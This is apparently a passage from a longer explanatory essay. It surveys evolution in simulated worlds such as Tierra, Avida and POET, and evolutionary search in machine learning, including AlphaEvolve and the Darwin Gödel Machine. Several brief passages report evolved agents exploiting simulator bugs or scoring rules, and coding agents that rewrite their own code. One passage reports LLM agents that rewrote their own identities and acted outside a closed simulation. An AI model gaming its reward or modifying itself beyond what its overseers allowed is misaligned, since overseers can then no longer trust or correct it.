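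A programmer can also save the simulation after each success, which isn't possible in natural evolution. Suppose intelligence needs two unlikely steps, each of which happens in one run out of a thousand. A programmer who started from scratch every time would need about a million runs on average. By saving the first success and restarting from there, the programmer would need only about two thousand partial runs. But this works only if someone can recognise the first success. In nervous systems that can't yet do anything clever, a lucky design might look no different from the others.

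Any lucky steps between a simple animal and a human would be harder to avoid. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code and something that can read it had to appear together. DNA is useless without the cell's machinery for reading it, but DNA also contains the instructions for building that machinery. A new word is no use to a speaker unless others understand it, and they have nothing to understand until someone speaks. The researchers use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, while most end in a stable state without a full code.

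This is a conjecture, and they don't estimate how rare success would be. If they are right, a programmer could write the genetic code into the simulation but would still have to wait for language to evolve, or supply it ready-made and give up the claim to have evolved it. We can learn little about this last step from the record on Earth. Selection has produced clever animals more than once, including crows and octopuses, but we know of only one case in which such animals led to people, and we would have found that case however rare such steps are.

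## What evolution in simulated worlds has produced

Researchers can run a simulated world hundreds of times from the same starting point and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with the Earth. Since about 1990, they have watched programs in these worlds evolve parasitism, logic, walking and cannibalism. No world has produced anything as intelligent as a mouse, and most stopped producing anything new after a while.

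### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. It held short programs, each with its own simulated processor. Ray wrote the first one by hand, using 80 instructions. It only measured itself, copied itself into free memory and started again. Its offspring inherited the code with occasional copying errors. Tierra did not score the programs, but once they filled 80 per cent of the memory, a routine Ray called the reaper began killing them, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors.

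Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation. It has only 32 instructions, whereas some versions of the language used in Core War have about 10^11, counting the numbers that each instruction can contain. Tierran programs also find code by searching for a matching pattern instead of going to an exact address.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a bit flip turns the first pattern into the second, the program treats its middle as its end and produces a daughter of only 45 instructions, with no copying routine. Programs can't overwrite one another, but they can run one another's code, so the daughter copies itself with a neighbour's routine. Because they had less to copy, these parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts, as Ray (1996)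 explains in *parasites*.

Some hosts then evolved resistance, and a longer parasite evolved that overcame it. Later programs captured the parasites' processors and used them to copy their own code. This wiped out the parasites and left a population of close relatives. Some of these shrank to 61 instructions by relying on their neighbours to pass control back to them. Cheats of 27 instructions evolved that sat between the neighbours and intercepted control as it was passed.

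Ray hadn't planned any of this, but most of these programs succeeded by being shorter or by exploiting others. In the longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, genomes stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and stayed there. When Ray gave larger programs more processor time, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions, but longer programs aren't necessarily more capable. Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty.

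### Creatures with bodies

The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows creatures made of jointed blocks that Karl Sims evolved in a simulated physical world in 1994. Sims selected them for swimming, walking, jumping, following or competing for a green cube. Each creature inherited a set of linked descriptions, each specifying a body part, its joint and some neurons. A description could refer back to itself, so one description could produce a row of leg segments, each with its own nerve circuits.

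In the contests, two creatures had eight simulated seconds to gain control of the cube. If they finished at distances d1 and d2 from it, the first creature's score was

f1 = 1 + (d2 − d1) / (d1 + d2)

A creature that finished 1 unit from the cube while its rival was 3 units away scored 1.5, and the rival scored 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by reaching the cube or by keeping its rival away. Tall creatures could have won by falling over onto the cube, so Sims made them start further back. A bibliography kept by Langdon quotes Sims's warning that bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures."

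The contests produced a variety of strategies and counter-strategies, although Sims had to judge by eye how interesting they were. Sims used a supercomputer, but by 2001 several groups had repeated the work on ordinary PCs, according to *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*. Yet almost twenty years after Sims's experiments, evolved creatures still did nothing clearly more complex than following a light, which some of Sims's creatures had already done.

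Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, also from 1994, was a flat world in which agents could see, eat, fight and mate. An agent's genes set its body traits, such as size, and the layout of its neural network, which then learned during the agent's life. Once a population could sustain itself by mating, the program no longer scored the agents. Foraging and flocking evolved. In one version, having offspring took no energy from the parents, and a population evolved that stayed in one place, mated and ate its offspring. Innovation eventually slowed in Polyworld too.

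### Stepping stones in Avida

In Tierra, programs gained nothing from computation that didn't help them copy themselves. Avida, a later system, gives extra energy to programs that perform logic functions. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population had 3,600 programs on a grid and started from a 50-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. Each offspring inherited its parent's code, with random errors, and replaced either its parent or a neighbour.

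The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and gives a 1 wherever they match. For the shorter inputs 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. EQU needs at least five NANDs, along with instructions that move the data. The simplest functions doubled a program's energy, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

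| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU produced more genotypes than those rewarded for every function, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. They failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could evolve. In the first EQU program the researchers analysed, 35 instructions were essential to EQU, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

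No particular intermediate function was necessary. At least one population in ten still evolved EQU, whichever one or two functions went unrewarded. This is encouraging for anyone planning a rerun, because they might not need to guess the exact route. The route could also include a harmful mutation. In the lineage the researchers analysed, the mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

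Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that rewarding the intermediate steps had biased the experiment. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good answer to doubts that selection can build complex features, but it is less helpful for evolving a mind. The researchers knew how to construct EQU and set the rewards accordingly, but nobody has a similar list of the steps to reasoning. The rewards also stopped at EQU, so selection could not favour anything harder.

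Rival organisms can supply some of the selection pressure that a designer would otherwise have to program. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later Avida study, parasites infected hosts by performing the same logic functions that the hosts used to take up resources. Hosts could escape infection by changing functions, and they evolved more complex functions than hosts without parasites did.

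### Rewarding novelty

If nobody can list the steps in advance, one option is to reward anything new. Lehman and Stanley tried this in 2011 with novelty search. Their simulated robots had to find their way through a maze, and each inherited a small neural network that could gain neurons and connections by mutation. An ordinary fitness function would score a robot by how close it finished to the exit. Novelty search ignores the exit and scores a robot by how far it finished from the places where the most similar earlier robots finished:

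novelty = (1/k) × (sum of the distances to the k nearest earlier end points)

If k is 3 and those distances are 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is 3. A robot that hits a wall in a new place is worth keeping, but once enough robots have hit that wall, a robot has to go round it to count as new.

| Maze | Selected for closeness to the exit | Selected for novelty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
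| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as selection for closeness to the exit. In the hard maze, selection for closeness did no better than chance because it kept breeding from robots stuck in dead ends near the exit.

The last row shows a serious limitation of novelty search. With the outer walls gone, a robot could reach a new place by wandering across the empty space outside. Novelty search works when the world allows only a limited number of ways to be different and most of them lead to something useful. The researchers also decided what counted as different, which here was the robot's end point. A mind could differ from earlier ones in endless pointless ways, so evolving one would require a much better measure.

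### Evolving the tasks as well

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) evolves obstacle courses along with the robots that cross them, combining novelty with a task that each robot has to master. A two-legged robot gains points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling, and it solves a course by scoring 230. A new course counts as suitably difficult if a robot scores between 50 and 300 on it, and the most unusual courses get priority. POET also regularly tests the robots on one another's courses and replaces a course's robot if another does better there.

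These exchanges could produce better gaits. One robot on flat ground learned to move without fully standing up. POET moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand and jump, and then back to flat ground, where it eventually scored 349. The original crouching gait reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

The researchers also trained new robots directly on courses that POET had solved. On the courses with wide gaps, rough ground or high stumps, none scored above 40. The robots learned to stop in front of an obstacle, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Gradually making the course harder, from flat ground to the target, also failed on the more difficult courses, even with as much computation as POET had used. This supports the idea that useful stepping stones often lie off the direct path. But the comparison favours POET, because the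 researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved, and POET can't be given a target course.

The original POET stopped producing new courses after about 20,000 rounds. *Enhanced POET* (2020) replaced the short list of numbers that described each course with a small neural network of the kind that drew Picbreeder's pictures. The network gives the height of the ground at each point and can grow by mutation, so in principle it can describe any landscape. A run of 60,000 rounds took 12 days on 750 processor cores. New courses kept appearing throughout, but the robots still only walked.

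### Replicators from random code

All these worlds started with something that could already reproduce or that the simulator copied. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and separated them again. Because the code could rewrite itself while running, the two programs could both come out changed. There was no fitness function, but in 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

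This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation, so they concluded that replicators arise mainly when programs modify themselves and one another. The results also depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared, although handwritten replicators could spread.

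Two years later, an overlapping team at Google largely withdrew the conclusion about interaction. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could recognise a replicator as soon as it appeared, before it spread, and they compared the original method with generating random programs.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs ran together and changed one another | 5 million |
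| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value counted as a command | 94,000 |

Interaction needed about 53 times as many programs as the best random method to find a replicator. That method's designers had the advantage of knowing which bytes a replicator needs, and interaction still did better than completely random bytes. Even so, interaction is not an especially powerful way to find replicators in this system, although they need it to spread.

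Self-copying can be easy to find in a suitable language, which is encouraging for someone who wants to start a simulation before the origin of life. But this is little evidence about the later steps. The replicators kept competing and changing after they took over, but all they did was copy themselves.

### Reinforcement learning in place of evolution

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, expected the path to human-like AI to pass through nature-like simulations, but thought it too expensive to simulate evolution and learning together. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. They therefore rewarded agents directly for what natural selection favours, the survival of their genes. At each step an agent received

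reward = sum, over all living agents, of the share of its genes that each one carries

An agent with one living relative that shares half its genes gets a reward of 1 for itself and 0.5 for the relative. When the agent dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes expected to survive it.

In one grid world, five families gathered food, attacked one another and reproduced. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Next they learned to gather enough food to reproduce, and as families grew, relatives began killing one another. Then they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. Families trained with an evolution strategy consistently died out quickly when the researchers put them in the same world as these families.

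Despite the title, hardly any evolution took place. Offspring were exact genetic copies, and behaviour came from the learning algorithm rather than from genes. The agents didn't have to evolve a way of recognising relatives, because they could observe kinship. The evolution strategy they beat was not designed for worlds with several learning agents. The experiment is better evidence about what agents can learn from a reward for spreading their genes than about what mutation and selection can produce.

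### Large models as inventors and judges

Clune did not know how a program could distinguish good new worlds from bad ones. Several recent systems use a large model for this. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reviews some of them, including OMNI, which chooses the next task by using a language model to judge what people would find interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses the model to write the code for new worlds, so it isn't limited to obstacle courses.

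Similar methods can search through existing kinds of artificial life. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Akarsh Kumar, Stanley and others used a model trained on images and text to examine pictures of simulated worlds. They searched for worlds that matched a written description, worlds that kept changing in ways that were new by the model's measure, and a set of worlds as different from one another as possible. A program can examine far more worlds this way than Sims could judge by eye. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) pursues open-ended discovery in worlds made of neural cellular automata, grids in which small neural networks update the cells.

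Other projects populate their worlds with language models. *TerraLingua* (2026) places them in a shared world without set objectives. *OpenLife* (2026) gives them lasting memory and limited resources and lets them act outside a closed simulation. It reports that agents rewrote their own identities, adapted to a hostile environment and changed their surroundings to suit themselves.

These are probably the most varied behaviours in any artificial world so far, but they are poor evidence about evolution because the agents had already learned from human writing. Using a model to evaluate worlds raises a milder form of the same problem. It directs the search towards things people already find interesting, whereas early nervous systems evolved on Earth without such guidance.

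### How to tell whether evolution is open-ended

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms instead of levelling off. This is hard to measure, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on a definition. Some measures make sense only in Avida. According to *TerraLingua*, one reason for the disagreement is that most definitions require researchers to say in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system may produce something they had not thought of.

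In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed one of the best-known tests of whether a simulated world keeps producing new adaptations. It compares the world with a copy in which survival is random. Genes or other components count as adaptive if they last longer than chance would allow, and the world passes if new adaptive components keep accumulating. Geb, a world built by Alastair Channon, passed in 2001, but its organisms were far less diverse and complex than those in nature.

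*Enhanced POET* instead counts the new courses that a system invents and solves. A course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for every robot so far, including retired ones, and some robot later solves it, so the system gets no credit for repeating old challenges or inventing impossible ones. But the count can rise forever even if the robots never learn to do anything except walk.

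A more mathematical test uses repetition. A closed system of three on-off switches with fixed rules has only eight states, so it must start repeating within eight steps. If the switches also respond to their surroundings, they may go on longer. *PEPA* (2026), a paper about a robot that sets its own goals, gives the test as

τ_s > t_P or τ_f > t_P

Here τ_s is the time before the organism's states repeat, τ_f is the time before its rules repeat, and t_P is the time an equivalent isolated system would take to repeat. This test is too easy to pass as stated. Three switches that copied the results of coin tosses would probably pass, even though they would not be evolving.

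### Why progress levels off

The simplest explanation for why progress stopped is too little computation. Tierra's ancestor needed 813 instructions to copy itself, and Tierra's memory held about 375 such programs, so even the longest run lasted only about 9,400 generations at that rate. Human ancestors went through as many in the last 235,000 years. But some experiments stopped progressing for other reasons. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genotypes than the successful ones, and the original POET had plenty of computing time left when it ran out of courses.

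Others blame the simplicity of the worlds. Once a program in Avida can do everything that earns energy, it has little left to gain except faster copying. Adding parasites to Avida led to more complex functions, which supports this explanation. But a larger world isn't necessarily richer. Removing the walls of the maze gave the robots more space and made the problem almost unsolvable.

The best evidence for poor encodings comes from *Enhanced POET*. *Enhanced POET* also changed how the algorithm measured novelty, but with the old encoding, the new measure produced the same range of courses as before, so the new encoding probably accounts for most of the improvement. Because the encoding described the courses, the result also supports the view that the old world was too simple. The encoding of the robots matters as well. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), robots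 whose neural networks could grow solved more courses than robots with fixed networks.

All these worlds may also lack some principle that operates in nature. Lehman and Stanley thought the mistake was to select for a goal. They drew on biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that complexity in nature can increase without selection favouring it. Life began near the minimum complexity that a cell needs to reproduce, so lineages that changed at random had more room to become complex than to become simpler. If that is right, strong selection could even hold complexity back.

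However, it may be fairly easy to make complexity grow in a simulated world. In Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, a formula assigns an effectively arbitrary fitness to any group of elements, however large, so larger groups always offer new possibilities. But because the fitness values are arbitrary, a larger group gains nothing from being cleverer. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) uses such minimal models to study how complexity grows. *Genesis* (2026) is a platform for testing which parts of an artificial world keep evolution going without a fitness function.

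It is hard to show that simulated evolution is missing a principle, because a failed experiment may only have needed a bigger computer or a richer world. It is also hard to rule this out. *Enhanced POET* had not levelled off by the end of its runs, but its robots only became better at crossing rough ground, and nothing in their world would have rewarded the ability to think about anything else.

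## What evolutionary search does in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers mostly use evolutionary search to adjust language models that gradient descent has already trained, or to improve programs that people have already written. Both are narrower jobs than filling an artificial world with creatures. Some of these methods resemble evolution much less than their names suggest.

### Evolution strategies

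An evolution strategy makes many copies of one network, adds small random changes to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well. Let θ be the network's parameters, ε a list of random numbers of the same length, σ the size of the changes and F the score. The direction of the move is the average, over many random draws of ε, of

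F(θ + σε) × ε / σ

Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b, both now zero, and the score is 2a + b. The score rises fastest when a increases twice as fast as b. Let σ be 0.1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, let each random number be 1 or −1.

| ε | Score | Score × ε / σ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | −0.1 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.3 | (3, 3) |

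The last column averages (2, 1), which is exactly right. But half the rows wrongly point towards lowering b, because a single score isn't enough to tell which parameter was responsible.

This problem grows with the size of the network. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for every unit an update moves in the useful direction, it moves about √((d − 1)/N) units in irrelevant ones, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With a million parameters and 100 copies, that is 100 units. Making the irrelevant movement as small as the useful movement would take about a million copies.

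Gradient descent avoids this by working backwards through the network from its error to calculate the slope for every parameter at once. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. With a million parameters, gradient descent gets a million slopes from one example, while an evolution strategy gets one score from each test.

The advantage shrinks when nobody can calculate the slope. A video game returns a score but no formula connecting it to the player's parameters, so reinforcement learning also has to estimate the slope from noisy trials. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning on such problems. On most Atari games, evolution strategies matched a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time but needed 3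 to 10 times as much play. Skipping the backward calculation made up for some of this, and using many processors at once made up for more. Each processor could reconstruct the others' random changes from a shared list, so they only had to exchange scores. With 1,440 processors, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes.

### Evolution strategies on language models

For several years after that, researchers applied the method only to networks of up to a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues then used it in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) to adjust every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 copies of the model per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by answering 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

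They compared the results with those of GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. GRPO has a model answer each question several times, then uses gradient descent to make the better answers more likely.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After GRPO (better of two versions) | After the evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
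| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this lead in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same puzzle and got 56.4 per cent with GRPO and 53 per cent with the evolution strategy. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons. The two teams' GRPO scores for this model differ by more than 40 points, far more than the gap between the two methods in either study, so the first study's comparison probably depended heavily on how well GRPO was working.

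Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged what the model already knew. As training on Countdown continued, the model's score on an older test of common sense fell by about 10 per cent from its peak, while the GRPO model's score held steady. The evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They found that only a small share of the parameter changes affected performance, and they blame the forgetting on overfitting to a small training set. In their tests, GRPO improved a model's first answer more, but models trained with the evolution strategy were more likely to find at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO models trained on easy problems did worse than the untrained model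 at both 16 and 32 attempts.

All these experiments began with a model trained by gradient descent, but Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch. This required far more copies of the model, so they reduced the memory and computation needed for each copy's random changes. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million parameters, but their method, EGGROLL, can build a full set of changes by multiplying two lists of 4,096 random numbers. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the variance of the estimate.

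With 1,048,576 copies per update, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar size trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step. Training it took about 180 times as much processor time. The two networks had different designs, so the small difference in error is weak evidence about the training methods. The experiment does show that random changes and scores are enough to train a simple language model.

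### When every copy is worse than the original

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the formula gives about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful one. Training still works, mainly because language models tolerate a lot of random change to their parameters. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that the total movement during training was within a few per cent of what a random walk would produce. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a model is to adjust.

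Dailey and colleagues also noticed that, after an early stage of training, the original kept improving even though all 30 copies were usually worse than it, which would be impossible under natural selection.

Suppose the original scores 70 and three copies score 58, 60 and 62. In a space with so many dimensions, random changes all have almost the same length, so each copy loses about the same number of points from the distance it moved. The remaining differences in score depend on the direction each copy moved. The update subtracts the average score of 60, then moves towards the third copy's changes and away from the first's. Averaging over all the copies cancels much of the harmful movement, so the new version can score above 70. In one test, the researchers instead moved the model the usual distance in the direction of the best copy alone, and it improved more slowly.

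A population of mice in which every mutant was worse than its parents would not improve, because the next generation consists of actual offspring. This kind of evolution strategy, by contrast, keeps none of the mutated copies. It seems fair to call it a noisy way of following a slope, using random variation and scores. Dailey and colleagues call it a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent, but their own analysis measures its progress by how far it moves along the gradient.

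The evolution strategy's success is therefore weak evidence for genetic algorithms, which do depend on good offspring. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared the two on an artificial landscape with 128 parameters, where ripples along some of the dimensions made most small moves harmful. When 32 or more dimensions had ripples, the genetic algorithm never found the main peak, because even its best offspring were worse than their parents. A larger population helped little. When the ripples were shallow, the evolution strategy found the peak in all 24 runs, even with ripples along all 128 dimensions.

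### Evolving a learning algorithm

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) used something much closer to blind evolution. It evolved the program that sets up and trains a network, instead of adjusting the network itself. The designers supplied a frame with separate parts for setting up, predicting and learning, along with basic mathematical operations such as adding numbers and multiplying vectors and matrices, but no operation for calculating gradients.

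The system started from empty programs, made random edits, and kept the programs that learned best on small tasks. It eventually produced neural networks trained by gradient descent. When the designers started it from an existing algorithm and changed the task, it also produced versions of known techniques, such as making smaller updates as training goes on.

Random variation succeeded here in producing a learner that nobody had written into the starting programs. The result is also relevant to Clune's hope that a slow outer loop could discover good learning methods. But the evolved programs were short, the tasks gave partial credit for partial learning, and the methods the search found were already known.

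### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system in which a language model proposes the edits. A user gives it a description of a problem, a simple program that already works, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator to a fitness function. The system then repeats four steps:

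1. Take some earlier programs from the archive and put them into a prompt.
2. Ask a language model to propose changes to the code. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast model supplies a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one supplies deeper suggestions.
3. Run the changed program and score it with the evaluator.
4. Add it to the archive if it works and ranks highly enough.

The archive also keeps some programs with lower scores. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the archive can divide programs into separate populations, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. A mediocre program can then survive long enough to lead to a better one.

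In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that their system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent. For instance, it set a record in 11 dimensions by arranging 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms optimised by the system now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

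Other systems soon caught up on some of these problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), whose code is public, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The most famous mathematical results of 2026 went well beyond AlphaEvolve's and came from models that wrote proofs, whereas AlphaEvolve mostly searches for better constructions and faster programs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

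The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to design, evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead.

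The archive starts with one simple agent, and the system then goes through 80 rounds of the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own test, propose one improvement and edit its own code to make it.
3. Test the new agent on a few programming problems, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

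Favouring agents with fewer offspring sends the search to neglected branches. Suppose an agent's chance of selection were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scored 40 and had three offspring would get a weight of 10, while one that scored 30 and had none would get a weight of 30.

On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own work. Versions of the system that kept no archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, did worse.

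The researchers had deliberately started with a basic agent, which left plenty of room for improvement. The language model inside the agents and the rules for choosing parents never changed. Stronger language models have since beaten both scores.

Some successors remove these limits or change how they choose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* explains that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This measure is closer to biological fitness than a test score is, because an agent that performs badly can still have descendants that perform well. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task.

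| Method | Source of variation | What happens to the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Random changes to every parameter | The method averages their changes, then discards them |
| AutoML-Zero | Random edits to a program | The best performers have offspring |
| AlphaEvolve | A language model's edits to a program | Good programs of several kinds survive |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's edits to its own program | Every working agent survives, and good ones with few offspring breed more |

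### A proposal is not a random mutation

A language model's proposal is far more likely to be useful than a random mutation, because the model has learned from human code and mathematics.

Suppose a program needs a new routine of 200 characters, and each character could be any of 100 symbols. There are 100^200, or 10^400, possible strings. Blind mutation could find a good routine only through a series of small improvements, and such a series may not exist. A language model can write the whole routine at once because its training data included many similar routines.

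People also supply knowledge during the search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on packing 26 circles into a square. It reached its designers' published result in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert hints, but in only one of three when the prompt was a plain description of the problem.

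How people state the problem can matter even more. On one inequality problem, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve and the other search methods all reduced the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

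These systems show that selection can extend existing knowledge. Their success doesn't show that blind variation could produce intelligence, because most of what makes their proposals useful came from people.

### Removing the evolutionary loop

A defender of evolutionary search can accept this and still argue that selection leads to solutions the language model would not find alone. The model may propose a hundred small changes and be unable to predict which will work, but selection lets the next proposal build on the one that did. The obvious test is to remove the evolutionary loop and let the same model keep proposing changes.

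Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each. The first method sampled independent programs from the model and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second gave the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the better ones, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

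*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing search methods by number of proposals gives evolution an unfair advantage. Evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, so one proposal uses about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as a fresh attempt. If a proposal takes 30,000 tokens and a fresh attempt takes 5,000, then 1,000 proposals should be compared with 6,000 fresh attempts.

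They made this correction for three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and by 23 to 28 per cent in three. In the remaining one, the independent attempts were slightly ahead. These margins probably understate evolution's advantage a little, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended and the independent attempts had nearly stopped.

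All three large wins were on the Heilbronn problem, which is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A good arrangement can be improved by repeatedly moving its points slightly, so building on earlier work helps. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good.

It is less clear whether a search needs to select the best earlier programs to build on. On a Heilbronn problem, Gideoni and colleagues' independent attempts scored 0.0334, while showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs that worked led to a score of 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve's. Much of the benefit there seems to have come from having earlier programs to revise. But on the 11-dimensional sphere problem, neither simple method got beyond 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so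 the gap doesn't show how much its selection contributed.

Selection shows a clearer benefit in some studies. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs for managing mobile networks and gave each method 64 proposals per run. The evolutionary versions kept improving throughout, while prompting alone improved little after the first few attempts. The comparison counted proposals rather than tokens, so the evolutionary versions may have used more computation. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) showed on the same five tasks that the size of the budget can also change which evolutionary method looks best. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

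### Why the score has to be cheap and reliable

Evolutionary search has to score many candidates. In the token study, each method had 8,000 proposals per task, and EGGROLL's largest experiment tested more than a million copies for every update. This is practical when a computer can do the scoring quickly. To score a circle packing, the computer only has to confirm that no circles overlap or cross the edge of the square, then add up their radii. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system for optimisation problems, where users can specify what they want in numbers.

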